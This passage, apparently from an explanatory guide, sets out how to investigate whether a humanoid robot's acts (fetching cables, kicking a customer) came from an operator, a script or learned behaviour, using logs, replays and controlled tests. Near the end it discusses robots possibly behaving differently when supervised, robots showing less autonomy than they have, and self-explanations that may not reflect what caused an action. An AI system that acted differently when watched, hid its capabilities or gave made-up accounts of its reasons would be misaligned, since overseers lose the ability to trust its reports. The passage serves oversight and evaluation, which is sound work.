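Random variation can't explain 18 fetches against none. The robot doesn't need a remote operator either, since it fetched cables just as often without one. In the most informative condition, the altered command, the robot went for cables even though the order didn't include any, so an empty tray seems enough to send it to the shelf once it is working. It may be following a script for empty trays. If engineers find no such script, the robot has shown initiative in the operational sense, but of a rather mechanical kind. If the altered command had stopped the fetching, the robot would more plausibly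 have been finding a way to complete the order.

Engineers can also replay the original scene by feeding the recorded camera images to a copy of the policy that isn't connected to a robot. If the copy outputs a walk to the shelf in 90 of 100 replays, the policy can produce that action without an operator. An operator may still have triggered the walk on the day by clicking on the shelf a second earlier, and only the logs from that afternoon can rule this out.

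#### Cutting the remote link safely

Unplugging the whole connection is a poor test of whether a person is driving the robot. A robot with a watchdog timer like the one in the Siemens cell would halt either way, and one whose policy runs on a remote server would stop even with no person involved. The site should therefore block only the operator's motion commands and leave the safety link working. Nobody should be inside the fall zone, and the robot shouldn't be carrying anything heavy, because an operator may be steadying the robot when the commands are blocked.

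The operator and the software can also share control, as they did with the arm in Collier and colleagues' study. The study measured the angle between the direction the person commanded and the direction the arm moved. If the operator pushes straight ahead while the software proposes an equally strong movement to the left, and each has half the influence, the angle is 45 degrees. A site that logs the operator's command and the final movement can calculate this angle for every moment. A large angle shortly before a breach suggests that the software redirected the robot. A small angle is harder to interpret, because the operator and the software may have agreed.

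#### Repeating the Saratov scene

Volga Store could test the robot in an afternoon. It would put a dummy where the customer stood and try four conditions several times each: a push, a touch on the back, both, and neither. If Syoma kicks after every touch, with or without a push, the employee probably pressed a button. If it kicks after a push alone, when nobody nearby is holding a controller and the shop has blocked remote commands, remote control is unlikely. The kick could still be a programmed reaction, a reflex or a learned response, and engineers would need the robot's software to tell which.

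### What internal records add

Command and version logs can provide evidence that video cannot. A command log that covers every control channel shows whether somebody started a routine, and a version log shows whether the policy had changed since the last similar scene. Many robots have separate programs for balance, stored routines and learned skills, so a record of which program sent each movement would distinguish a reflex from a script. In Urumqi, one log entry with the name of a stored routine and the time of a button press might have settled the matter.

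A missing entry is weaker evidence, because somebody may have used a control that the log doesn't cover, such as a button on the robot's back. The clocks for the command log and the video must also agree. If the log's timestamps are two seconds late, a button press that caused a kick can seem to have followed it.

Engineers can also record the movements the policy evaluated, its confidence in each, and any written plan it produced before moving. If a plan contains the line "cable tray empty, get new tray", and engineers can show that deleting the line stops the trip, they have good evidence of how the robot selected the action. Without that test, the line may have accompanied the trip without causing it. Even a complete record of the calculation doesn't identify a goal, because none of the numbers in $\theta$ is labelled with one, such as "save time".

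### Why the robot's own explanation is weak evidence

Robots that can talk will also give reasons. If someone asks the packing robot why it went to the shelf, it might answer, "I noticed that we were out of cables." The answer may be true, but a language model can produce it from the video and the question, without access to whatever controlled the robot's legs. It would then be a plausible guess that a bystander could also have made.

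People can also write the explanation themselves. After the kick in Urumqi, the park published an apology in the robot's name. In Saratov, the shop announced that Syoma was undergoing an "emotional reset". These statements make the robot sound as if it has regrets or a temper, but they aren't evidence of what happened inside it.

An explanation becomes useful when it predicts something. If the robot went to the shelf because there were no cables, it should stay at the bench when the tray is full and go to the shelf when staff have hidden the cables under a cloth. Staff can test both predictions. An explanation that passes several such tests deserves some confidence, but that confidence comes from the tests and would be the same if the shift lead had given the explanation.

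### Conduct under observation

A supervisor may also wonder whether the robot behaves better when somebody is watching. No published workplace trial of a humanoid seems to have shown this, but the robot could still behave differently during inspections for simple reasons. A supervisor who stands 2 metres away triggers the speed limit for people within 3 metres, so the robot moves more slowly. A remote operator who knows about the inspection may drive more carefully. The site can check by comparing ceiling-camera recordings of shifts with and without a visible supervisor, using only moments when the same number of people were equally close to the robot.

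Makers can also design a robot to show less autonomy than it has. Sousa Silva and colleagues call this "performative autonomy". Their robot sometimes asked questions it didn't need answered, to keep human teammates aware of the task. A workplace robot that asks before every trip to the shelf may therefore be able to go without asking. If the supervisor has only seen it ask, the first update that removes the question needs the same tests as a new skill.
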